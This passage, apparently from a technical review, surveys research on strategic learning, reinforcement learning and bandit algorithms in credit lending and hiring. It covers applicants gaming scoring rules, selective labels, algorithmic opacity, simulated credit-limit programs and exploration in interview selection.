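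Shavit and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring the effect of the rule directly. The insurer or lender publishes a separate rule for each feature, possibly to different groups of applicants at the same time, and observes the average outcome under each. In a linear model, these results are enough to find the rule with the best average outcome. The lender in the example would learn that another point of weight adds $30 to profit, which is all it needs to set the weight, but not how much of the $30 comes from savings.

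The lender's terms can also affect repayment directly. For example, a lower interest rate leaves borrowers with smaller payments. The strategic MDP allows for this because $R$ may depend on $a$. But the records provide only one average equation for each combination of state and action, so the lender has to assume something about the form of $R$ to separate the effect of the terms from the effect of what applicants did.

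### Outcomes only for the people accepted

The calculations with savings use profits from all applicants, so they do not account for selective labels. *Causal Strategic Learning with Competitive Selection* (Vo, Aadil and colleagues, 2023) proves that selection makes the rule an invalid instrument.

Suppose the lender quietly refuses anyone with less than $3,500 in savings. At a weight of 1, only people with secure jobs qualify, with average savings of $4,000 and an average profit to the lender of $100. At a weight of 2, everyone qualifies, average savings are $5,000, and average profit is $80. An extra $1,000 of savings appears to reduce profit by $20. The higher weight encouraged everyone to save, but it also let in applicants with insecure jobs.

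Vo and colleagues propose a correction that keeps the same people in the sample. The lender multiplies all its weights by the same number and selects applicants by rank. If everyone's features respond equally to the change, the ranking stays the same while everyone makes more effort. In the savings example, the responses differ but the ranking still stays the same. When a lender approves the top half under both rules, savings rise from $4,000 to $6,000 and profit rises from $100 to $120, which gives the correct figure of $10 in profit per $1,000 in savings.

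The correction is much harder to use when lenders compete, because applicants respond to all the lenders' rules at once and each takes at most one loan. Vo and colleagues therefore require the lenders to scale their rules in the same rounds. Rival banks have little reason to cooperate so closely on their own, and the paper argues that a regulator may need to organise this.

### A programme that people can game their way into

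A lender that knows exactly whom it can help may still help the wrong people if applicants can alter their records. *Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility* (Bong, 2026) considers a subsidised programme that helps people build credit. The lender wants to admit everyone who would benefit. Some applicants can improve their credit history by becoming an authorised user on someone else's card, which may not change their finances.

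Let $\tau(x)$ be the programme's average effect on people with original features $x$. The policy $\pi$ admits people on the basis of the features they show. Getting in is worth 1 to every applicant, even to those whom the programme harms, and $b_\pi(x)$ is the lowest cost at which a person can qualify. People therefore get in if $b_\pi(x) \le 1$. If $G^S$ is the average gain when people respond and $G^N$ is the average gain when they don't, then

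$$G^S(\pi) - G^N(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\tau(X)\,\mathbf{1}\{\pi(X)=0,\; b_\pi(X)\le 1\}\,\big].$$

This *manipulation-gap identity* adds up the effects on the people who get in only by changing their records. Suppose 20 out of 100 applicants do so, and 12 of them gain $50 each from the programme while the other 8 lose $100 each. Gaming then reduces the total gain by $200, or $2 per applicant. The gap can be positive if the original rule was too strict, because gaming then lets in people who should have qualified.

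Bong works out a correction for the case where $\tau(x) = \beta^\top x + \delta$ and moving one's features a distance $d$ costs $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}d^2$. Since getting in is worth 1, people will move up to $d = \sqrt{2/\lambda}$. The most that this can raise their score is

$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\lambda}}\;\|\beta\|.$$

If everyone faces the same costs, the lender should announce a threshold of $\rho$ instead of zero, because the people who can reach it are exactly those with a true effect of zero or more. The loan cutoff moved from 700 to 730 for the same reason.

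The corrected rule admits the right people, but it has a drawback that Bong's measure of welfare leaves out. Anyone with a true effect between 0 and $\rho$ has to alter their record to get into a programme that was meant for them, and for those near zero, the burden of doing so cancels almost all the benefit of admission. Honest applicants in this range who refuse to alter their record are not admitted.

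### When gaming is easier for some than for others

When manipulation costs differ, no single threshold suits everyone. In Bong's example, the low-cost group can raise its score by 0.90 and the high-cost group by only 0.35. Under the quadratic formula, the high-cost group's cost parameter is about 6.6 times as high. A threshold of 0.90 keeps out everyone whom the programme would harm, but people in the high-cost group need a true effect of at least 0.55 to get in, compared with zero for the low-cost group.

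The midpoint, 0.625, divides the error equally between the two groups. It admits some low-cost applicants with true effects as low as −0.275 and excludes high-cost applicants with true effects below 0.275. No other common threshold has a smaller maximum error. Separate thresholds of 0.90 and 0.35 would eliminate both errors in the model, though Bong notes that the law or the institution's own rules may forbid them.

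Bong also simulated three groups of applicants, who made up 60%, 25% and 15% of the pool and could raise their scores by 0.90, 0.70 and 0.35 respectively. The lender knew the manipulation costs but had to estimate the programme's effects. The table shows averages over 200 runs. A group's loss is the gap between its average gain and what it would gain if exactly the right people got in.

| Threshold | Average gain | Loss of the worst-off group | Share admitted |
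|---|---|---|---|
| No correction (0) | 0.163 | 0.168 | 87% |
| Smallest loss for the worst-off group (0.625) | 0.277 | 0.027 | 60% |
| Highest average gain (0.773) | 0.285 | 0.044 | 52% |
| No harmful admissions (0.901) | 0.283 | 0.073 | 45% |
| Separate threshold for each group | 0.297 | 0.003 | 53% |

Making some correction affects the average gain far more than the choice among the three common thresholds, whose average gains differ by less than 3%. The choice of threshold matters much more to the worst-off group, which loses almost three times as much at the strictest threshold as at 0.625.

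Harris and colleagues similarly conclude that if a lender gives weight to features that have no effect on repayment, two people who are equally likely to repay and equally able to improve can receive scores that differ by any amount, because one can change those features more easily. Using only the true causal effects as weights removes this kind of unfairness, which gives the lender another reason to estimate those effects.

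Bong's results cover only part of the problem of private information. The model assumes that the recorded features are enough to estimate the programme's effects without hidden confounding, that everyone in a group faces the same costs, and that every response is gaming. Chen, Chen and Li (2024), in *Practical Performative Policy Learning with Strategic Agents*, study applicants who change their features through genuine effort, which can also change their outcomes. An applicant who qualifies for the credit programme by paying off debt may need it more or less than before, and a threshold raised by $\rho$ may then admit the wrong people.

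Chen and colleagues also doubt that people calculate the best response to a complicated rule. They assume each applicant picks from a few options, such as retaking a test, and train a model to predict those choices from data, without assuming a formula for people's costs.

When Bong's simulated lender had to estimate both the programme's effects and the groups' ability to game, the correction still reduced the average loss from 0.128 to 0.012. The lender based its estimates on which applicants qualified and which did not. Bong warns that these estimates apply only to the score people faced at the time, since another score may be easier or harder to change. If people in a group respond unpredictably or value the programme differently, a single figure may not fit the group's behaviour. A lender would therefore need to measure how hard its own score is for its own customers to manipulate, as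 researchers did for a phone-based credit score in Kenya.

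## Theory: standard learning algorithms facing people who respond

Instead of modeling its borrowers, a lender can run an ordinary learning algorithm that adjusts to the profit it earns. Because people's responses affect profit, the algorithm sometimes accounts for them on its own. Whether it does depends on how people respond and what they can see of the algorithm.

### Learning from average profit

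When action $a$ in state $s$ brings a reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, Q-learning updates its value estimate $Q(s,a)$ for that pair:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big].$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ is the weight on the newest result. If the estimate is 1, the reward is 2, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and there are no future effects, the new estimate is 1.1. The algorithm usually takes the *greedy* action, the one with the highest estimate, but occasionally tries a random one. In a fixed environment, it ends up following the best policy almost all the time if it tries random actions less and less often but never stops.

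*AI in Action* (Waizmann, 2025) studies Q-learning in an environment that isn't fixed. A firm runs the algorithm indefinitely and meets a new consumer each period. Each consumer deals with the firm once and makes the best choice given what they know. The state of the economy is drawn at random each period, independently of the past, so the term for future value drops out. The firm's estimates are then essentially the average past profit for each action in each state.

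### Repair or return

In Waizmann's main example, a retailer's customers have bought a defective product. The retailer can provide high-quality service in-house or outsource to a low-quality service, and each customer either asks for a repair or returns the product. The economy has three states. Each cell below lists the retailer's payoff first and the customer's second.

| | State 1: repair | State 1: return | State 2: repair | State 2: return | State 3: repair | State 3: return |
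|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | 2, 3 | 0, 2 | 2, 3 | 0, 2 | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Low quality | −1, 0 | −2, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 4, 0 | 3, 1 |

Customers prefer a repair if service quality is high and a return if it is low. If they can see the quality before they choose, high quality always earns the retailer 2, while low quality earns −2, 1 or 3, depending on the state. The algorithm learns to provide high quality in states 1 and 2 and low quality in state 3. A retailer that knew all the payoffs and could commit to a quality level would do the same.

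Now suppose customers get only an impression of the quality, which is right 99% of the time. This changes what the algorithm learns in state 2 but not in states 1 and 3, because in those two states one quality level earns more than the other whatever customers do.

Waizmann calls an algorithm *transparent* if customers see its inputs, meaning the current state and all past states, actions and profits. They can then work out which quality level it currently favours. If it favours low quality in state 2, they return the product. Low quality then earns 1 and an experiment with high quality earns 0, so low quality looks better in the records. High quality can't last, because customers who expect it ask for repairs. An experiment with low quality then earns 3, and eventually its average overtakes that of high quality. As in the choice between strict and lenient lending, the stable policy is the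 less profitable one.

Waizmann proves that an algorithm can get stuck in this way however accurate the customers' impressions are, unless they are perfect. A customer should ask for a repair only if high quality is more likely than not. If an algorithm that favours low quality still tries high quality 10% of the time, the probability that a good impression is correct is 92%. If it tries high quality 1% of the time, the probability is 50%, and at 0.1% it is only 9%, so the customer dismisses the good impression as a mistake. As experiments become rarer, customers stop reacting to what the retailer does, and the algorithm can no longer learn that high quality would win them over.

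An *opaque* algorithm hides its past results and the current state from customers. They still know that the retailer provides high quality in state 1 and low quality in state 3. If the three states are equally likely, at least a third of customers get high quality, whatever happens in state 2. After a good impression, the probability of high quality is therefore at least 98%, so customers keep acting on good impressions. In state 2, high quality now earns 1.98 on average and low quality 1.02, so the algorithm learns to provide high quality.

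This requires states like 1 and 3, in which the retailer's choice doesn't depend on customers' reactions. If the economy were always in state 2, customers could correctly expect low quality every time, and hiding the records wouldn't get the algorithm out of the trap.

With equally likely states and nearly perfect impressions, the retailer averages 2.33 per period when the algorithm is opaque and 2 when it is transparent and stuck. Customers also do better under opacity, averaging 2.33 instead of 1.67. Any single customer would still benefit from more information, but customers who act on the records stop rewarding good service, which leaves later customers worse off. Opacity helps customers here because the retailer's most profitable policy in state 2 is also best for them. If borrowers disliked a lender's most profitable policy, opacity would hurt them by helping the algorithm find it.

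Waizmann also compares the algorithm with a manager who plans ahead. When customers see the records, the manager can do at least as well as the algorithm, and sometimes better, because she knows that bad service today will put people off tomorrow. When customers don't see the records, she has no reputation to protect, and an algorithm with well-chosen settings does at least as well as she does because it is too slow to take every short-term gain.

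### When the environment responds to the policy itself

The customers in Waizmann's model calculate their best response, which real people often don't. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) allows rewards and transitions to depend on the policy in any way. The name comes from Newcomb's problem, a philosophical puzzle in which a predictor puts money in a box only if he expects the player to leave a second box alone.

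They consider learners, including Q-learning, whose estimates become accurate and which increasingly pick the action with the highest estimate. They prove that if such a learner settles on a policy, the policy must be *ratifiable*, meaning that each action it takes is the best one available while that policy is in force. A performatively stable policy meets the same requirement, so Q-learning has the same weakness as repeated retraining and could settle on strict lending but never on lenient lending.

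Bell and colleagues illustrate this with self-driving cars. If a car drove cautiously on randomly chosen days, other drivers wouldn't know which days those were, and caution would look worthwhile. But once drivers know that these cars are always cautious, they cut in front of them. In a numerical version, giving way earns 5 more than standing firm under any fixed policy, so the only ratifiable policy is to always give way. Yet a car that always gives way earns 5, while one that never does earns 10.

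In other cases the algorithm never settles. Suppose a lender has time to verify either the income or the debts on each application, and dishonest applicants lie about one of them. They lie about each as often as the lender checks the other. Catching a lie is worth 10. This is a lending version of Death in Damascus, another puzzle that Bell and colleagues analyse. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose which to check at random with equal chances, which catches half the lies and earns 5 per application.

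A learner that takes its greedy action except in rare experiments can't settle on this policy, because it always favours one check. It verifies incomes until its experiments show that more people are lying about debts, then switches. Over several years it may make both checks equally often, but it makes the same check in long runs that applicants can anticipate. If it makes the check it doesn't currently favour 1% of the time, it earns about 0.2 per application.

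Some algorithms do better by changing their choices less abruptly. A *softmax* learner gives every action some probability, which rises smoothly with the action's estimated value. In a lopsided version of the puzzle, where the best policy is to pick one action two-thirds of the time, a simulated softmax learner reliably found that policy if it reduced its randomness slowly. But Bell and colleagues also construct a problem where such a learner almost surely never settles, even though a ratifiable policy exists, so a lender can't assume that a more random algorithm will solve the problem.

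### People who train the algorithm

Customers who stay with a company for years have reason to care about what its algorithm learns from them. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry's *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* distinguishes naive users, who do what suits them at the moment, from strategic users, who also consider how their behaviour will affect what the algorithm offers them later.

In their example, a film site sorts people into horror fans, comedy fans and people who like everything. One user enjoys four in five of the horror films and one in five of the comedies. If she clicks on everything she likes, the site offers her an even mix and she enjoys half of the films. If she ignores every comedy, the site classifies her as a horror fan and she enjoys almost four in five. The site earns money from clicks, so it benefits too.

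This causes a problem when the site considers changing its algorithm. Its records suggest that she never watches comedies, which is true only under the present algorithm. Cen and colleagues prove that a forecast from such records can be badly wrong even if the new algorithm is almost identical to the old one and the site's model can represent nearly any pattern of behaviour. If users were naive, a sufficiently detailed model could make the forecast as accurate as the site liked. The proof constructs users whose preferences cause the error, so it shows that the error is possible but not how common such users are.

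A lender could easily make the same mistake. Suppose 30 of its 100 cardholders would like a cash advance each month, for a $10 fee, but only 5 take one because the other 25 think it would lower their credit limit. The lender would predict from its records that it would earn $50 a month in fees under a new rule that ignores cash advances when setting limits. It would actually earn $300 a month once customers trusted the rule.

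In hiring, the strategic user may be the employer. Cen and colleagues describe a platform that scores candidates and learns from whom the employer interviews and hires. A recruiter might pass over an unusual candidate she likes, to avoid getting a list of similar ones. The platform would then learn her strategy instead of her preferences, and might use the data to score other people.

Cen and colleagues recommend making strategic behavior unnecessary. They call an algorithm *trustworthy* if users gain nothing by planning around it and get at least a certain benefit from behaving naturally. A platform could offer several algorithms to choose from, such as separate searches for different kinds of vacancy, or give people a direct way to correct its assumptions about them. This suits recruiters and hiring platforms, whose interests mostly align. It is harder for a lender, because an applicant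 who is unlikely to repay may still want the loan, and no honest rule will give them an incentive to reveal their risk.

### Where the models stop

Waizmann's one-time consumer is a reasonable model of someone taking out a mortgage, but not of a cardholder, who may try to influence the algorithm's estimates. Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin (2024), in *Strategizing against Q-learners*, treat those estimates as the state of a system that a sophisticated opponent who knows the algorithm can steer, and calculate how much that opponent can gain. One borrower among thousands would barely change a lender's averages, but an organised group might have a larger effect.

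Another obstacle is that Q-learning must keep trying every action in every state. If a file has five features at ten levels each, there are 100,000 possible states. A lender making a few thousand decisions a year would never see most of them, so it would have to use a shared estimate for similar cases.

Waizmann's consumers also know the algorithm's starting estimates, learning rates and experimentation rates. Few borrowers could reconstruct a bank's estimates even if it published all its records. They might rely more on how the bank treats them, which would weaken the transparency trap. But they also can't make the calculation that keeps Waizmann's consumers responsive to an opaque algorithm, so the model's favourable result for opacity is uncertain too. All of Waizmann's results concern the long run, and they don't show how many customers the firm must serve to reach it.

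### Secrecy about what?

Waizmann's result supports hiding an algorithm's records, as long as customers still get an accurate signal of what the firm is doing now. If they see the firm's current actions perfectly, the algorithm finds the best policy whether or not its records are open. A lender can give applicants such a signal by publishing its current rule.

Another reason lenders usually keep their rules secret is that applicants can't easily game a rule they don't know. The main theoretical objection is that applicants will try to game it anyway. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) cite a campaign in Germany that collected data from the public to reverse-engineer the secret SCHUFA credit score. They define the *price of opacity* as the extra errors a firm makes when it hides a rule it designed for people who know it.

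The lender moved its cutoff from 700 to 730 because applicants could add up to 30 points to their scores. If everyone knows the new cutoff, the people the lender wants, those with an honest score of 700 or more, all get in. If people think the cutoff is 720, those between 700 and 719 raise their scores only to 720, those between 720 and 729 do nothing, and the lender refuses them all. Guessing too high excludes fewer of these people in this case. If they think the cutoff is 740, those between 710 and 729 raise their scores to 740 and get in, and only those between 700 and 709 give up.

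Ghalme and colleagues simulated a secret lending rule with 20,222 loan records from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending platform. Each simulated applicant inferred the rule from a sample of other people's results. Secrecy reduced the lender's accuracy by about 9 percentage points when the samples were small, and by about 4 points even when each applicant saw 4,096 examples. With few examples, the hidden rule wrongly refused roughly half of the qualified applicants whom an open rule would have accepted. People with few connections on the platform were at a particular disadvantage because they had fewer examples to learn from. The researchers used Prosper's own risk scores as the correct answers, so the test doesn't measure the effect on repayment.

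Secrecy can also slow down a lender that keeps correcting its rule. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models applicants who respond to an average of past rules, with less weight on older ones. After the lender fixes a mistake, applicants keep responding to the faulty rule for a while, which causes more mistakes. If each rule counts 90% as much as the one after it, the worst-case number of mistakes can be roughly ten times as high as with an open rule. Shao and colleagues prove this for the least favourable sequence of applicants, so secrecy may cause far fewer extra mistakes for a typical lender.

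These results weaken the case for secrecy but don't settle it. Ghalme and colleagues acknowledge that the price of opacity can be negative, because wrong guesses sometimes cancel the rule's own errors. They also show that a firm that knows how people will guess can design its rule accordingly. More importantly, their comparison assumes that applicants act on their guesses. If hardly anyone did, the lender could keep its cutoff at 700 and spare honest applicants the effort of reaching 730. The choice therefore depends on how many people would respond to a published rule and how many already respond to a secret one. A field experiment in Kenya has measured what disclosure costs a lender. In some places, the law also limits how much a lender or employer may hide.

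## Tests on the records of lenders and employers

Companies rarely let an untested program experiment on their customers or applicants, so researchers usually start from old records. Rawat gives the example of a firm that has ten years of transaction logs and wants a better pricing rule without running new experiments. The records don't show what would have happened under a different rule, so researchers have to estimate it. For lending they have mostly built simulators, and for hiring the main study uses statistical corrections. Only one of the three lending programs described here learned from real customers.

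### Credit limits at a Latin American app

Rappi, a delivery app in Latin America, issues a credit card. In *Optimizing Credit Limit Adjustments Under Adversarial Goals Using Reinforcement Learning*, Alfonso-Sánchez, Solano and colleagues (2024) used Rappi's records from June to December 2021 to learn which customers should get a higher limit. They decided against experimenting on customers because seemingly random raises would be poor service and the effect of a raise takes three months to appear.

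Their program goes through the customers one at a time and either raises the limit by a fixed percentage or leaves it alone. The state contains the customer's card use, spending and payments over the past three months, along with their missed payments, limit and interest rate. It also contains the total change so far in the company's *provisions*, the money it sets aside for expected losses. The reward for a raise is the difference it makes to expected profit over the next three months, where the profit from action $a$ is

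$$3\,i\,\bar B(a)\,(1-p) \;-\; p\,\ell\,\big[B + c\,(L(a)-B)\big].$$

The first term is interest and the second is the provision. Here $i$ is the monthly interest rate, $\bar B(a)$ is the predicted average balance, $p$ is the probability of default, and $\ell$ is the share of a debt that the lender loses in a default. The current balance is $B$, the limit is $L(a)$, and $c$ is the share of unused credit that customers typically spend before they default.

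Suppose a customer owes $400 on a $1,000 limit, and raising the limit to $1,200 would increase the average balance to $450. If $i$ is 4%, $p$ is 5%, $\ell$ is 80% and $c$ is 50%, the raise brings in $5.70 more in interest and adds $4 to provisions, for a gain of $1.70. But the formula uses the same $p$ for both actions. If the raise itself increased the risk of default from 5% to 6%, the lender would lose $5.24 on it.

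The simulator predicts $\bar B(a)$. Alfonso-Sánchez and colleagues built it from the records of 12,258 customers, using the company's 3,290 past raises. It first predicts whether a customer will have no balance, a small one or a large one, and then estimates the amount. On test data, its errors added up to 54% of the total balances, compared with 136% for a model that predicted the average balance for everyone.

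They then trained a program on another 11,101 customer records with Double Q-learning, a version of Q-learning that keeps two sets of estimates so that it is less likely to overrate actions that happened to turn out well. The program recommended raising the limit for 19% of customers. In the simulator, it earned more than raising every limit, raising none or choosing at random. It also beat a model of the company's past decisions and several simple rules based on credit scores or missed payments.

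The same simulator trained and scored the program, so these results show that the program found a good policy for the simulator, but not that Rappi would earn more from real customers. The task is also only a contextual bandit problem, because the running total of provisions doesn't enter the profit formula and a raise for one customer doesn't affect the profit from the next. The lender could solve it by comparing two predicted profits for each customer.

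Hidden causes can bias the simulator. It estimates the effect of a raise by comparing customers who got one with customers who had similar files but didn't. If Rappi's staff gave raises to people they expected to spend more for reasons not in the file, the estimate includes spending that would have happened anyway. The risk is smaller if the company applied a fixed rule to recorded data, but Alfonso-Sánchez and colleagues describe its approach only as "ad-hoc". They recommend that a human analyst approve the program's decisions, which could bring private judgement into the next set of records.

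An experiment can avoid this problem. Alfonso-Sánchez and colleagues cite a trial by the economist Deniz Aydin at a large Turkish bank, which randomly selected pre-approved customers to receive a higher credit limit. Borrowing rose by 0.11 lira in the first quarter for every extra lira of credit. A lender that ran a similar trial on its own customers could check whether its simulator predicts a similar effect.

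The simulated customers can react to a raise, because their predicted balance depends on the new limit, but they can't change their behaviour in response to the policy that decides who gets one. The program favoured people who used between 20% and 40% of their limit and rarely chose anyone who used less than 5%. Real customers who learned this could put their groceries on the card for three months to get a raise. The company might welcome the extra spending, but its estimates for that range would no longer fit the people in it. Alfonso-Sánchez and colleagues advise rebuilding the simulator after six months because customers may change their behaviour. Like repeated retraining, this would account for the change only after it happened.

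### Advanzia Bank's simulated cardholders

Advanzia Bank, a card issuer in Luxembourg, has tested programs that plan further ahead. *AI-Powered Credit Limit Decisions for Revolving Credit* (Bousoulas and Grassitelli, 2025) describes how two of the bank's analysts trained programs to set limits every month for two years. The programs could keep a customer's limit or raise it by one of nine amounts, up to 40%. The state had five features: the current risk of default, the risk over 12 months, the share of the limit in use, its three-month trend, and the size of the limit. The reward was interest minus losses from default.

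The 1,000 customers were artificial. Bousoulas and Grassitelli intended them to resemble riskier German cardholders, but wrote the equations for their behaviour by hand. Leaving out random noise and a small adjustment for risk, a customer with limit $L$ uses this share of it:

$$0.4\,\sqrt{L/10{,}000}.$$

Someone with a €500 limit therefore owes about €45, while someone with a €10,000 limit, 20 times as high, owes €4,000, almost 90 times as much. A higher limit reduces the share of the debt that the bank recovers after a default, from 69% to 54% in this example, but does not affect the probability of default, which follows a preset curve.

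These equations strongly favour large limits. The simulated customers started with limits averaging about €300, and after two years the two programs had raised the average to €8,400 and €8,800. The simulator assumes that more credit never makes anyone more likely to default, so it can't show whether customers with a history of credit problems could handle such an increase, which a real bank would want to know.

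Bousoulas and Grassitelli compared the programs with a conventional optimiser that was given all the equations and the future default risks. Over 24 months the optimiser earned €458,000. A program based on Q-learning with neural networks earned €349,000, 76% of that. The other program, an *actor-critic*, trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate how promising each state is. It earned €312,000, or 68%. It lost more at first than the Q-learning program but was earning more per month by the end, about €27,000 against €24,000. The paper's conclusion puts the best program's total at more than €380,000 and over 85% of the optimum, which doesn't match the results table. The actor-critic reaches 85% only in monthly profit after the limits have settled.

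The case for reinforcement learning here is that it could adapt when the optimiser's equations no longer hold. The paper leaves tests under different default risks, such as those in a recession, for future work.

In this simulation, programs make every decision and equations determine every outcome, so no loan officer's private knowledge affects the results. If a bank estimates the equations from its records, hidden causes become a problem again. Customers with high limits may borrow more partly because the bank gave high limits to people who wanted to borrow. As in the Rappi study, the simulated customers respond to their limits but not to the rule that sets them. For example, rising card use is a warning sign in the model, but no simulated customer tries to hide it.

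### Lending to find out who repays

Credit-limit programs deal with existing customers. A lender choosing among new applicants also has to decide whether to accept people it knows little about, since it sees repayment only from those it accepts. Kiatsupaibul, Chansiripas and colleagues treat this as a bandit problem in *Reinforcement Learning in Credit Scoring and Underwriting* (2024, first posted in 2022). In each round, 100 simulated applicants from four groups apply, and the lender approves either one or ten. The state consists of each applicant's group and other features, and the history of past loans. A repaid loan earns 0.2 and a default costs 0.8, so on average the lender makes money only on people whose risk of default is below 20%, while the average risk is about 27%.

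They compared three ways of choosing applicants. A *greedy* lender picks those with the lowest estimated risk, which is how Kiatsupaibul and colleagues characterise ordinary credit scoring. A lender using *Thompson sampling* draws one set of plausible risk estimates at random and acts as if they were correct, so applicants whose risk is uncertain sometimes get a loan. A lender using *information-directed sampling* weighs the profit it gives up on an applicant against how much it would learn from the loan. All three lenders estimated risk with logistic regression, in which each feature raises or lowers the risk according to a fixed weight. The table shows which did best over 50 simulations with four groups.

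| How the simulation generates defaults | Same applicants every round, one loan | New applicants every round, ten loans |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Information-directed | Information-directed |
| Neural network | Information-directed | Greedy |

The greedy lender did worst in both logistic simulations because it settled too early on one group and learned little about the others. But it did best when there was only one group and new applicants arrived every round, because the changing pool gave it enough variety to learn from. When a neural network generated the defaults, the lenders' model was too simple for the data and no lender made a profit. Exploration therefore helps most when the lender's model can use the resulting data well.

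The lenders in these simulations see everything their own decisions depend on, so the data lack the kind of confounding a loan officer introduces. Applicants also don't respond strategically. Each new pool comes from the same population whatever rule the lender used before, so an applicant from a favoured group is as risky after a hundred rounds as in the first.

### When a loan changes the next credit score

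In the simulations of new applicants, a loan doesn't affect the borrower's future, but in reality repayment builds a credit history and default damages it. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model this with a score $x$ and a probability of repayment $\rho(x)$. A loan changes the score on average by

$$\Delta(x) = c_+\,\rho(x) + c_-\,(1-\rho(x)),$$

where $c_+$ is the gain after repayment and $c_-$ is the (negative) change after default. Applicants whom the bank refuses keep their score.

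WhyNot, a software package for testing causal methods, turns the model into a lending simulator that can run for many rounds. The simulator takes its credit scores and repayment probabilities from real data. WhyNot's *Delayed Impact* lists default settings in which the bank lends to anyone with a score of at least 650. If the borrower repays, the bank earns 1 and the borrower's score rises by 75. If the borrower defaults, the bank loses 4 and the score falls by 150. These are the average results for three levels of risk.

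| Chance of repayment | Bank's profit | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −1.00 | −15 |
| 75% | −0.25 | +19 |
| 90% | +0.50 | +53 |

The bank breaks even when 80% of borrowers repay, and borrowers' average score starts to rise at 67%. A bank that seeks only profit will therefore refuse some people whose scores would improve, but it won't lend to people whose scores would fall on average. Liu and colleagues prove that the same holds whenever the bank needs a higher repayment rate to break even than borrowers need for their average score to rise. A rule that requires equal approval rates for two groups can make the bank lend to people like those in the first row, which lowers the average score of the group the rule was meant to help.

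These delayed effects are a reason to use a full MDP instead of a bandit. Suppose an applicant has a 75% chance of repaying a first loan, and a 92% chance of repaying a second if their score rises by 75 points. The first loan loses 0.25 on average, but it has a 75% chance of leading to a second loan worth 0.60, so the two together earn 0.20 on average. A bandit would refuse this applicant, but a learner that plans ahead would lend.

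This example depends on the simulator's strong assumption that the score determines the chance of repayment. An actual repayment may only show that the borrower was already reliable. The lender still benefits from learning this, but raising someone's score by other means wouldn't make them repay. The simulator can represent a hidden trait that lasts from one loan to the next, such as a secure job, only through the score and the borrower's group.

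The lender changes the population, but applicants do not respond strategically. Their scores change after the bank acts, so ordinary transition probabilities can describe the change. If the bank raises its threshold from 650 to 700, a simulated applicant with a score of 680 does nothing, whereas a strategic applicant would raise their score by 20 points before the bank made its decision.

WhyNot has a separate credit simulator for this kind of response. It uses the model from the 2020 paper on performative prediction and a public credit dataset. Before each decision, applicants shift three features in the direction that the lender's rule rewards, each in proportion to its weight in the rule. Their true outcomes stay the same, so every response is gaming. Every applicant shifts each feature by the same amount, so the lender can cancel the effect by moving its cutoff. The simulator omits the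 harder case in which some applicants can manipulate their features more easily than others.

The delayed-impact simulator is more useful for studying hidden causes. It calculates whether each refused applicant would have repaid, so researchers can check a method's predictions for those applicants. They can also create a confounder by giving the two groups different thresholds and then deleting group membership from the records. WhyNot's *Simulators* warns that the package models the technical difficulties of causal inference and is not meant to be a realistic model of the world.

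### A hiring program that explores

Like a lender considering new applicants, an employer choosing whom to interview learns nothing about the people it turns away. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested a bandit on applications to a Fortune 500 company. Their data covered 88,666 applications from January 2016 to April 2019 for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and about 90% of interviews did not lead to a hire.

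The program decides whether to interview each applicant. Its inputs are the applicant's education, work history, referrals, race and gender, and the type of job they applied for. The reward is 1 if the applicant gets and accepts an offer, minus the cost of the interview. An applicant's quality here means the chance that an interview leads to a hire.

Li and colleagues compared two programs, both trained on the 2,617 people recruiters had interviewed before 2018. Each program then selected as many of the 39,947 applicants from 2018 and 2019 as the recruiters had, retraining after every 100 applicants. The *supervised* program used a form of logistic regression and picked the people with the highest predicted chance of being hired. Its initial model was only moderately accurate. Given one interviewee who got the job and one who didn't, it ranked them correctly 64% of the time, compared with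 50% for a coin flip.

The other program was an *upper-confidence-bound bandit*, which adds an exploration bonus to the prediction $\hat p(x)$ for a person with features $x$:

$$\text{score}(x) = \hat p(x) + 1.96\,\sqrt{(x-\bar x)^\top V^{-1}(x-\bar x)}, \qquad V = \sum_j (x_j-\bar x)(x_j-\bar x)^\top.$$

Here $\bar x$ is the average applicant and the sum runs over the people in the training data. The square root is large for people who differ from the average in ways that are rare in that data. The score is roughly the top of a 95% confidence interval, so the program ranks people by how good they could plausibly be.

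Suppose the only feature is whether someone has a theatre degree, and 100 out of 2,500 past interviewees had one. The bonus is then 0.19 for a theatre graduate and 0.01 for anyone else. If the predicted chance of a hire is 10% for theatre graduates and 20% for the others, their scores are 0.29 and 0.21, and the theatre graduate gets the interview. After 300 more interviews with theatre graduates, their bonus falls to 0.09 and the bonus for the others rises to 0.02. If the predictions haven't changed, theatre graduates now score 0.19 and the others 0.22, so the program stops favouring theatre graduates. For a rare feature, the bonus roughly halves each time the number of interviewees who have it quadruples.

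The two programs chose very different people.

| | Recruiters | Supervised program | Bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and Hispanic share of interviews | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of interviews | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Estimated share of interviews leading to a hire | 10% | 32% | 27% |

The bandit had no diversity target. Black and Hispanic applicants received slightly larger bonuses on average, partly because there were fewer of them in the data and partly because of other features correlated with race or ethnicity. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from the data, the Black and Hispanic share of the bandit's selections fell to 14%, still above the recruiters' share. The bonus shifted towards Asian applicants, whose education and work histories looked more unusual once the program no longer had data identifying them as members of the largest group.

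Most of the improvement in hiring over the recruiters seems to come from better prediction, since the supervised program improved on them at least as much without exploring. Exploration mainly changed who got an interview. It appeared to lower the hiring rate by 5 percentage points, but the estimates over time were too noisy to show a clear difference between the programs.

### Estimating what recruiters never saw

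The demographic figures are direct counts, but the hiring rates for the two programs are estimates because of selective labels. Li and colleagues handle the missing interview results in three ways.

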